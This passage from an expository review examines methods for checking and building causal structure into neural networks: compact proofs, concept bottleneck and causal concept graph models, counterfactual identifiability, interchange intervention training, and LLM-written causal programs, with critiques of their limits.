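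Some weaker guarantees recover only blocks, which are groups of numbers that jointly represent one concept. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove that interventions on whole blocks keep their meaning under any reversible rearrangement of the numbers inside each block. Mixing between blocks can destroy that meaning. For example, if A and B are yes/no variables and A is replaced with A xor B, setting the original A to 0 requires copying the current value of B into the new variable, so a simple intervention now depends on B. Some explanations happen to survive such mixing, but only changes that keep the blocks separate are safe for every explanation.

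These guarantees depend on assumptions that are hard to check for a language model, since nobody has a list of the variables behind its training text. A recovered variable still needs a name, which has to come from labels or human judgement. As with a probe, the researcher also has to intervene on the network to test whether it uses the variable.

### Using an explanation in a proof

Swaps cover only the inputs that researchers try. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test that covers every input. They use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy.

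They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one layer and one attention head, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. The networks attend more to larger numbers, then copy the number that receives the most attention. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

One can prove a network's accuracy without explaining how it works by running it on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. An explanation allows a shorter proof. For example, Gross and colleagues prove that if a network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that combine those numbers. Wherever the explanation doesn't match the network exactly, they assume the difference does as much harm as possible. A poor explanation leaves large differences, so the resulting proof guarantees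 little.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of it | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder handling of errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs rely more on the explanation, and the gap between 70.2% and the true accuracy shows that the explanation is incomplete. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was generally stronger for networks that fitted the simplified account more closely. A short proof with a strong guarantee is therefore good evidence that an explanation captures most of what matters. It doesn't show that the explanation is unique, because a different one could lead to an equally good proof.

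The last two rows also show why the method is hard to scale. The explanation is much the same in both, but the guarantee halves because of how the proof combines errors. In another attempt, Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices that the network multiplies together. The actual error was small, but the worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. Deeper networks have more steps at which errors could multiply. The researchers suggest that guarantees about typical errors, instead of the worst possible ones, might avoid this problem.

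*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to evaluate any mechanistic explanation. Compounding errors remain a problem, however, and Gross and colleagues' networks lack the feed-forward layers found in ordinary language models. The method also needs an exact definition of a right answer. For causal questions, a known SCM can provide one, so researchers could try to prove how often a small network answers counterfactual questions correctly. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network would be a natural candidate, but it has twelve layers, and these proofs cover only one.

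## Systems built to show their causal structure

Researchers use interchange interventions and compact proofs to work out what a network does after it has been trained. Others design systems whose causal steps an inspector can read directly. This helps only if the visible steps actually produce the output. Most of these designs also lose some accuracy or handle a narrower range of tasks.

### Predicting through named concepts

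In 2020 Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model, which makes a prediction in two stages. The first stage turns a raw input, such as a photograph, into concepts that people named in advance, such as "smiling" or "has a beak". The second stage predicts the answer from those concepts alone. If the model has wrongly recorded an insurance applicant as a smoker, a user can correct that entry and rerun the second stage.

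Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, object that the standard design treats the concepts as unrelated. Correcting "smoker" changes the insurance premium but not the model's estimates of the applicant's health conditions, even though smoking affects them.

Their own models add a causal graph between the concepts. During training, the model learns to predict each concept from the others, while a penalty discourages loops and a threshold removes weak arrows. In use, the model first uses the image to predict the concepts that have no causes in the graph, then follows the arrows to predict the rest. The table shows average percentage accuracy over all the concepts and the final answer.

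| Model | Checkmark (artificial) | dSprites (artificial) | CelebA (faces) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90.15 | 99.53 | 79.55 | 94.85 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 90.34 | 99.55 | 79.00 | 92.17 |
| Model with a learned graph | 88.24 | 99.44 | 78.23 | 93.32 |

The model with the graph scored at most 1.9 points lower than an ordinary network. Dominici and colleagues give one point as an example of a competitive gap, but their model's gap was larger than that on three of the four datasets.

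Corrections had more effect with the graph, because a corrected concept also changes the concepts that depend on it. To simulate a user, the researchers replaced wrong concepts with the correct labels and measured accuracy on the variables they hadn't replaced. On CelebA, they report a gain of about 15 points after seven corrections, although the labels on their plot stop at 10. The standard models needed corrections to every concept for a similar gain.

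The graph also allows a kind of verification. If no path leads from "gender" to "income", changing the model's gender variable can't change its income variable. Dominici and colleagues tested this by choosing two connected concepts, fixing every concept that the first directly affects, and then changing the first. The second never changed. The design guarantees this result, because the model computes along the arrows and fixing those concepts blocks every path from the first to the second. Ordinary networks can't provide this guarantee, and in standard concept bottleneck models the same procedure left at least 97% of the original effect.

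This guarantee covers how the model reasons, but not whether its reasoning matches causes in the world. Dominici and colleagues give the example of a model that infers smoking from lung cancer and then heart attacks from smoking. The model might predict well even though its first step reverses cause and effect, since smoking causes lung cancer. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* also distinguishes a "causally transparent" model, whose steps a user can follow, from a "causally reliable" one, whose steps match the real causes.

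The published CelebA examples show that the direction of a learned arrow may mean little. In one, the model predicts "wearing lipstick" from "attractive". In another, adding lipstick changes "attractive" from no to yes. A graph without loops can't contain both effects, so the examples presumably come from different training runs.

### When a "what if" question has a single answer

Suppose a concept bottleneck model predicts that a face is attractive if it is smiling or has high cheekbones. Given a photograph of a smiling man with high cheekbones, would it still have predicted "attractive" if he hadn't been smiling?

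In the model's second stage, switching "smiling" to no and leaving the cheekbones high still gives "attractive". But smiling also raises the cheekbones, so whether the model would call the same man attractive in a photograph without a smile depends on how his cheekbones would have looked.

Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, show that the data may not settle this. In their example, 60% of smiling people and 30% of others have high cheekbones. Two SCMs fit these figures:

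- **Separate noise.** Unrelated random factors determine a person's cheekbones with and without a smile. His smiling face gives no information about his unsmiling one, so the chance that his cheekbones would still be high is 0.3.
- **Shared noise.** High cheekbones require one trait, which 60% of people have, plus either a smile or a second trait, which half of people have. Without a smile, 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% have high cheekbones, as before. But this man must have the first trait, so he needs only the second, and the chance is 0.5.

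The model's predictions on real photographs are identical in both cases, but the counterfactual answers are 0.3 and 0.5. Hwang and colleagues call a type of model "causally interpretable" for a question if all models of that type that fit the same data give the same answer. They prove that this holds exactly when the model uses no feature that the changed feature affects, apart from features that the question sets.

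For the question about smiling, the model must therefore ignore cheekbones. It can use gender, age and hair colour, because smiling affects none of them. To answer the question, a user extracts the permitted features from the photograph, changes "smiling" to no, and runs the classifier. The user needs to know what smiling affects but not the rest of the causal graph.

This restriction lowers accuracy when the excluded feature is informative. Hwang and colleagues measured the loss with 60,000 images of coloured digits, some with a bar across the top. The digit affects whether the bar appears, and the correct label depends on the digit, the colour and the bar. A model that used all three features was the most accurate, but the estimates of what it would predict for a different digit were badly wrong. A model that used only the digit and colour gave correct estimates. The formula that generated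 the labels implies that a perfect predictor would be right 90% of the time with all three features and about 85% without the bar.

Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on CelebA, where nobody knows the true counterfactuals. A model that used only smiling and gender consistently predicted higher attractiveness if the person had smiled, while models that also used cheekbones or an open mouth often didn't. The first result, which the researchers regard as common sense, is unsurprising because they used a linear classifier, in which changing "smiling" always moves the score in the same direction.

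An ordinary image classifier never qualifies, because changing any visible feature changes the image. A hybrid that uses the image alongside named concepts doesn't qualify either. This seems to exclude Dominici and colleagues' models, which represent each concept as a vector of numbers computed from the image. Hwang and colleagues warn that concept models with added causal structure often don't guarantee consistent answers, and they cite an earlier version of that work. But the two groups are mostly answering different questions, since Dominici and colleagues ask what happens inside the model when someone changes one of its variables.

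### Building a chosen algorithm into a network

Researchers can also choose an algorithm and train a network to follow it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced interchange intervention training, which uses swaps between inputs as training examples.

To train a network to add three numbers, a designer chooses which activations should hold a + b. During training, the method makes swaps such as the earlier one from (4, 5, 7) into (1, 2, 3). If the network's output after that swap is not 12, training adjusts its weights. The loss has one term for ordinary mistakes and one for mistakes after swaps. If the second term is zero for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

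The designer chooses the location before training, so no one has to search for it afterwards with a flexible map that might do the calculation itself. However, as with BERT's word pairs, the network could pass every swap while storing 4 and 5 separately and adding them later. The method also requires an algorithm that someone has already written down. If that algorithm adjusts for the wrong variable, a successfully trained network will do the same.

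Roy and Karmakar (2026), in *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers*, don't train their network at all. They derive every weight mathematically, so that a transformer carries out a known causal discovery algorithm on whatever data it receives. The algorithm looks for a table of arrow strengths, W, that predicts each variable from the others with a small squared error, using few arrows and no loops. It measures loops with

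h(W) = tr[(I + (W ∘ W)/N)ᴺ] − p

where p is the number of variables, W ∘ W contains the squared arrow strengths, I is the identity matrix, tr adds up the entries on the diagonal, and N is a power of two at least as large as p. Raising the matrix to a power multiplies arrow strengths along paths, and the diagonal collects the paths that return to their starting point. With two variables and N = 2, an arrow of strength a one way and b the other gives h = a²b²/2. This is zero only if at least one of the arrows is missing.

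Each update adjusts the arrow strengths to reduce both prediction error and loops, removes very weak arrows, and may raise the penalty on any remaining loops. A block of transformer layers performs one update exactly, and a stack of blocks performs several. For up to 16 variables, each block has 16 layers. Each block must also pass the current penalty multiplier to the next, because the update can depend on the multiplier as well as the arrows.

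An inspector therefore knows what every weight does, which is not true of any trained language model. In tests, the block's output matched that of a separate implementation of the algorithm to the precision of computer arithmetic. An outside program chooses the step sizes and decides when to stop, and the network uses a simplified form of attention. The ordinary attention models that Roy and Karmakar trained on the task didn't learn to do the update reliably. It is still not known whether training can find weights like the constructed ones.

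The transformer also reproduces the algorithm's mistakes, as it did on artificial data and seven published network structures. For example, suppose X has a variance of 4, and Y = 0.5X + noise, where the noise has a variance of 1. With the correct arrow, from X to Y, the algorithm can't predict X, so its squared error is 4 for X and 1 for Y, a total of 5. With the arrow reversed, it can't predict Y, which has a variance of 2, but it can predict X from Y with an error of 2, so the total is 4. Unless the penalty on arrow strengths is large, the algorithm chooses the wrong arrow, and the transformer does the same.

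### Causal models written as programs

A readable causal model can be a program instead of a network. A program for the supplement example would need only three short functions, for exercise, supplement-taking and health. An inspector could read each one, set supplement-taking to 1 and run the program.

CauSim, built by Astorga and colleagues, uses a language model to write SCMs in this form, one variable at a time. For each variable, the language model plans the change from a summary of the current program, writes the code while seeing only the parts the change affects, and then runs checks. The same procedure can turn an existing description into a program, a process the researchers call formalization.

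The researchers tested formalization with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the NIH Stroke Scale and two standard example networks called Asia and Cancer. They counted an attempt as successful if the program passed all the checks and had the same causal structure as a reference program, which GPT-5 had written and the researchers had verified by hand.

| Source | One step at a time | All at once |
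|---|---|---|
| NIH Stroke Scale | 52 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Asia | 84 of 100 | 69 of 100 |
| Cancer | 74 of 100 | 51 of 100 |

Working in steps helped every time, but nearly half the stroke programs were still wrong. Even a correct program represents only what its source describes. The stroke scale is a set of rules for adding up points from a neurological examination, so changing an item in the program shows how the patient's score would change, but not how the stroke would respond to treatment.

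Astorga and colleagues also used the programs to train Qwen2.5-3B, an even smaller model. The model attempted questions about interventions and counterfactuals, and the researchers trained it further on its correct solutions, moving from programs with two variables to programs with eight. All the training programs had meaningless four-letter variable names. The table shows the percentage of new questions that each model answered correctly.

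| Model | Meaningless names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 14.73 | 18.26 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 39.18 | 31.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.48 | 28.90 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 25.83 | 39.59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.73 | 60.88 |

The training more than doubled the score on meaningless names, and part of the gain carried over to medical names. It also carried over when the researchers described the medical systems in ordinary language. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B improved about as much from programs it had written as from programs written by GPT-5.

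These gains are in following a causal model that the question fully specifies. The systems were mostly free of noise, and when several counterfactual outcomes fitted the observations, any of them counted as correct. A learned model could therefore get full credit without detecting that the question had no single answer.

The training also doesn't make the language model easier to inspect. The program is transparent, but the trained model that answers questions about it is still an ordinary network. The model is wrong more than half the time, so anyone who has the program would get more reliable answers by running it.

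### A causal score that never tests the network

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) try to add a readable graph to an existing language model. Unlike the graphs in the similarly named models that Dominici and colleagues built, this graph plays no part in producing the language model's output, so its arrows need separate evidence.

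The researchers ran GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer language model, on three sets of reasoning questions and recorded its activations at layer 12. A sparse autoencoder broke these down into 256 features, of which 13 were active for each question. The researchers then fitted a linear formula that predicts each of the 64 most frequently active features from the others, with no loops among the features, and the weights in that formula are the arrows in the graph.

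To test the graph, they introduced a "causal fidelity score":

1. Choose a feature with many outgoing arrows and set it to zero in the fitted formula.
2. Calculate how much the formula's predictions change for the features its arrows point to.
3. Do the same for a randomly chosen feature.
4. Divide the first change by the second, and average over 20 such pairs.

Choosing features with the graph scored 5.65 on average, compared with 3.38 for choosing them by how much their activation varied, 2.48 by the size of their activation, and 1.03 at random. Meherab and colleagues take this as evidence that the graph identifies features with large causal effects.

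The score can't show whether an arrow is causal, because no step of the method changes anything in GPT-2. Setting a feature to zero in the formula changes a prediction by the feature's activation multiplied by the arrow's weight, whether or not the arrow is causal. A feature that only correlates with the outcome can therefore score well, as a barometer reading would in a formula that predicts storms.

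More basically, the arrows can't show one feature directly causing another while the model processes a question, because all the features come from layer 12, and GPT-2 computes that layer's activations from earlier layers, not from each other. Any relation between two features must come from the earlier layers or the questions themselves. The direction of an arrow is also doubtful, because the fitting method minimises squared error without allowing loops, much like the algorithm that selected the wrong arrow between X and Y.

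The number 5.65 is hard to interpret even as a description of the formula. Many randomly chosen features have no outgoing arrows, so their change is zero. In those cases, the method divides by a tiny fixed number instead and caps the ratio at 10. If half the pairs hit the cap and the rest had a ratio of 1.3, the average would be 5.65. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many pairs hit the cap, and suggest drawing the random features only from those with outgoing arrows. They also say users should treat the graphs as partial evidence.

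That change would make the comparison fairer, but the test would still not change anything inside GPT-2. A real test would set a feature to zero in GPT-2, let the remaining layers run, and compare the changes in later features and in the answer with the graph's predictions. The graph would have to include features from more than one layer.

### Wrong arrows and misleading names

A wrong arrow is most harmful when people rely on the graph to judge whether a system is fair. *Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (2020) warns that someone could use a wrong graph to conceal bias. Suppose an applicant's gender affects the income that a lender's system records, and that income affects the lending decision. A graph that leaves out the arrow from gender to income would imply that gender has no effect on the decision. Reading the graph wouldn't reveal the omission, so an inspector would need to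 change the gender in real applications, along with whatever the system infers from it, and see whether the decisions change.

The meaning of a learned variable is harder to check than its causal links to other variables. Bing, Wahl and Runge (2026), in *Structural Causal Bottleneck Models*, study models that learn short summaries of complicated causes. For example, rainfall in West Africa may depend on whether the Pacific is in an El Niño phase, not on the temperature at every point in the ocean. They prove that, under certain conditions, the data determine such a summary up to a reversible relabelling. This is enough to estimate effects if the causal graph is known, but it does not establish what the summary represents.

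Even when training data include labels for a concept, the model's output for that concept can also encode other information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a concept model estimates how likely it is that someone takes the supplement and passes that number to the second stage. It might learn to output 0.9 for takers who exercise and 0.7 for takers who don't. Both numbers mean "probably takes the supplement", but the second stage can use the difference to distinguish takers who exercise from those who don't. A user who saw only the concept's name would attribute to the supplement a prediction that was partly based on exercise.

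Passing only a strict yes or no for each concept would remove this channel, but it can reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Dominici and colleagues therefore use vectors, which can carry much more unnamed information. In their fairness example, blocking the path from "gender" to "income" stops the gender variable from affecting income. But the vectors for other concepts could still carry visual cues to a person's gender, and the graph wouldn't show it.

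*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) represents each concept as a vector so that it can encode how something appears as well as whether it is present. It measures how much of the output each concept causes in tasks such as driving and aircraft control. This is better evidence than finding that a concept is active, but the effect measured is that of the whole vector, including anything the concept's name doesn't describe.

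An interchange intervention could check for leakage. A researcher would choose two people who both use the supplement, one who exercises and one who doesn't, and copy the model's "takes the supplement" vector for one into its computation for the other. If the vector contributes only what its name describes, the prediction should stay the same. A change would show that the vector carries something else that the model uses, and repeating the swap with people who differ in only one respect could help identify it.
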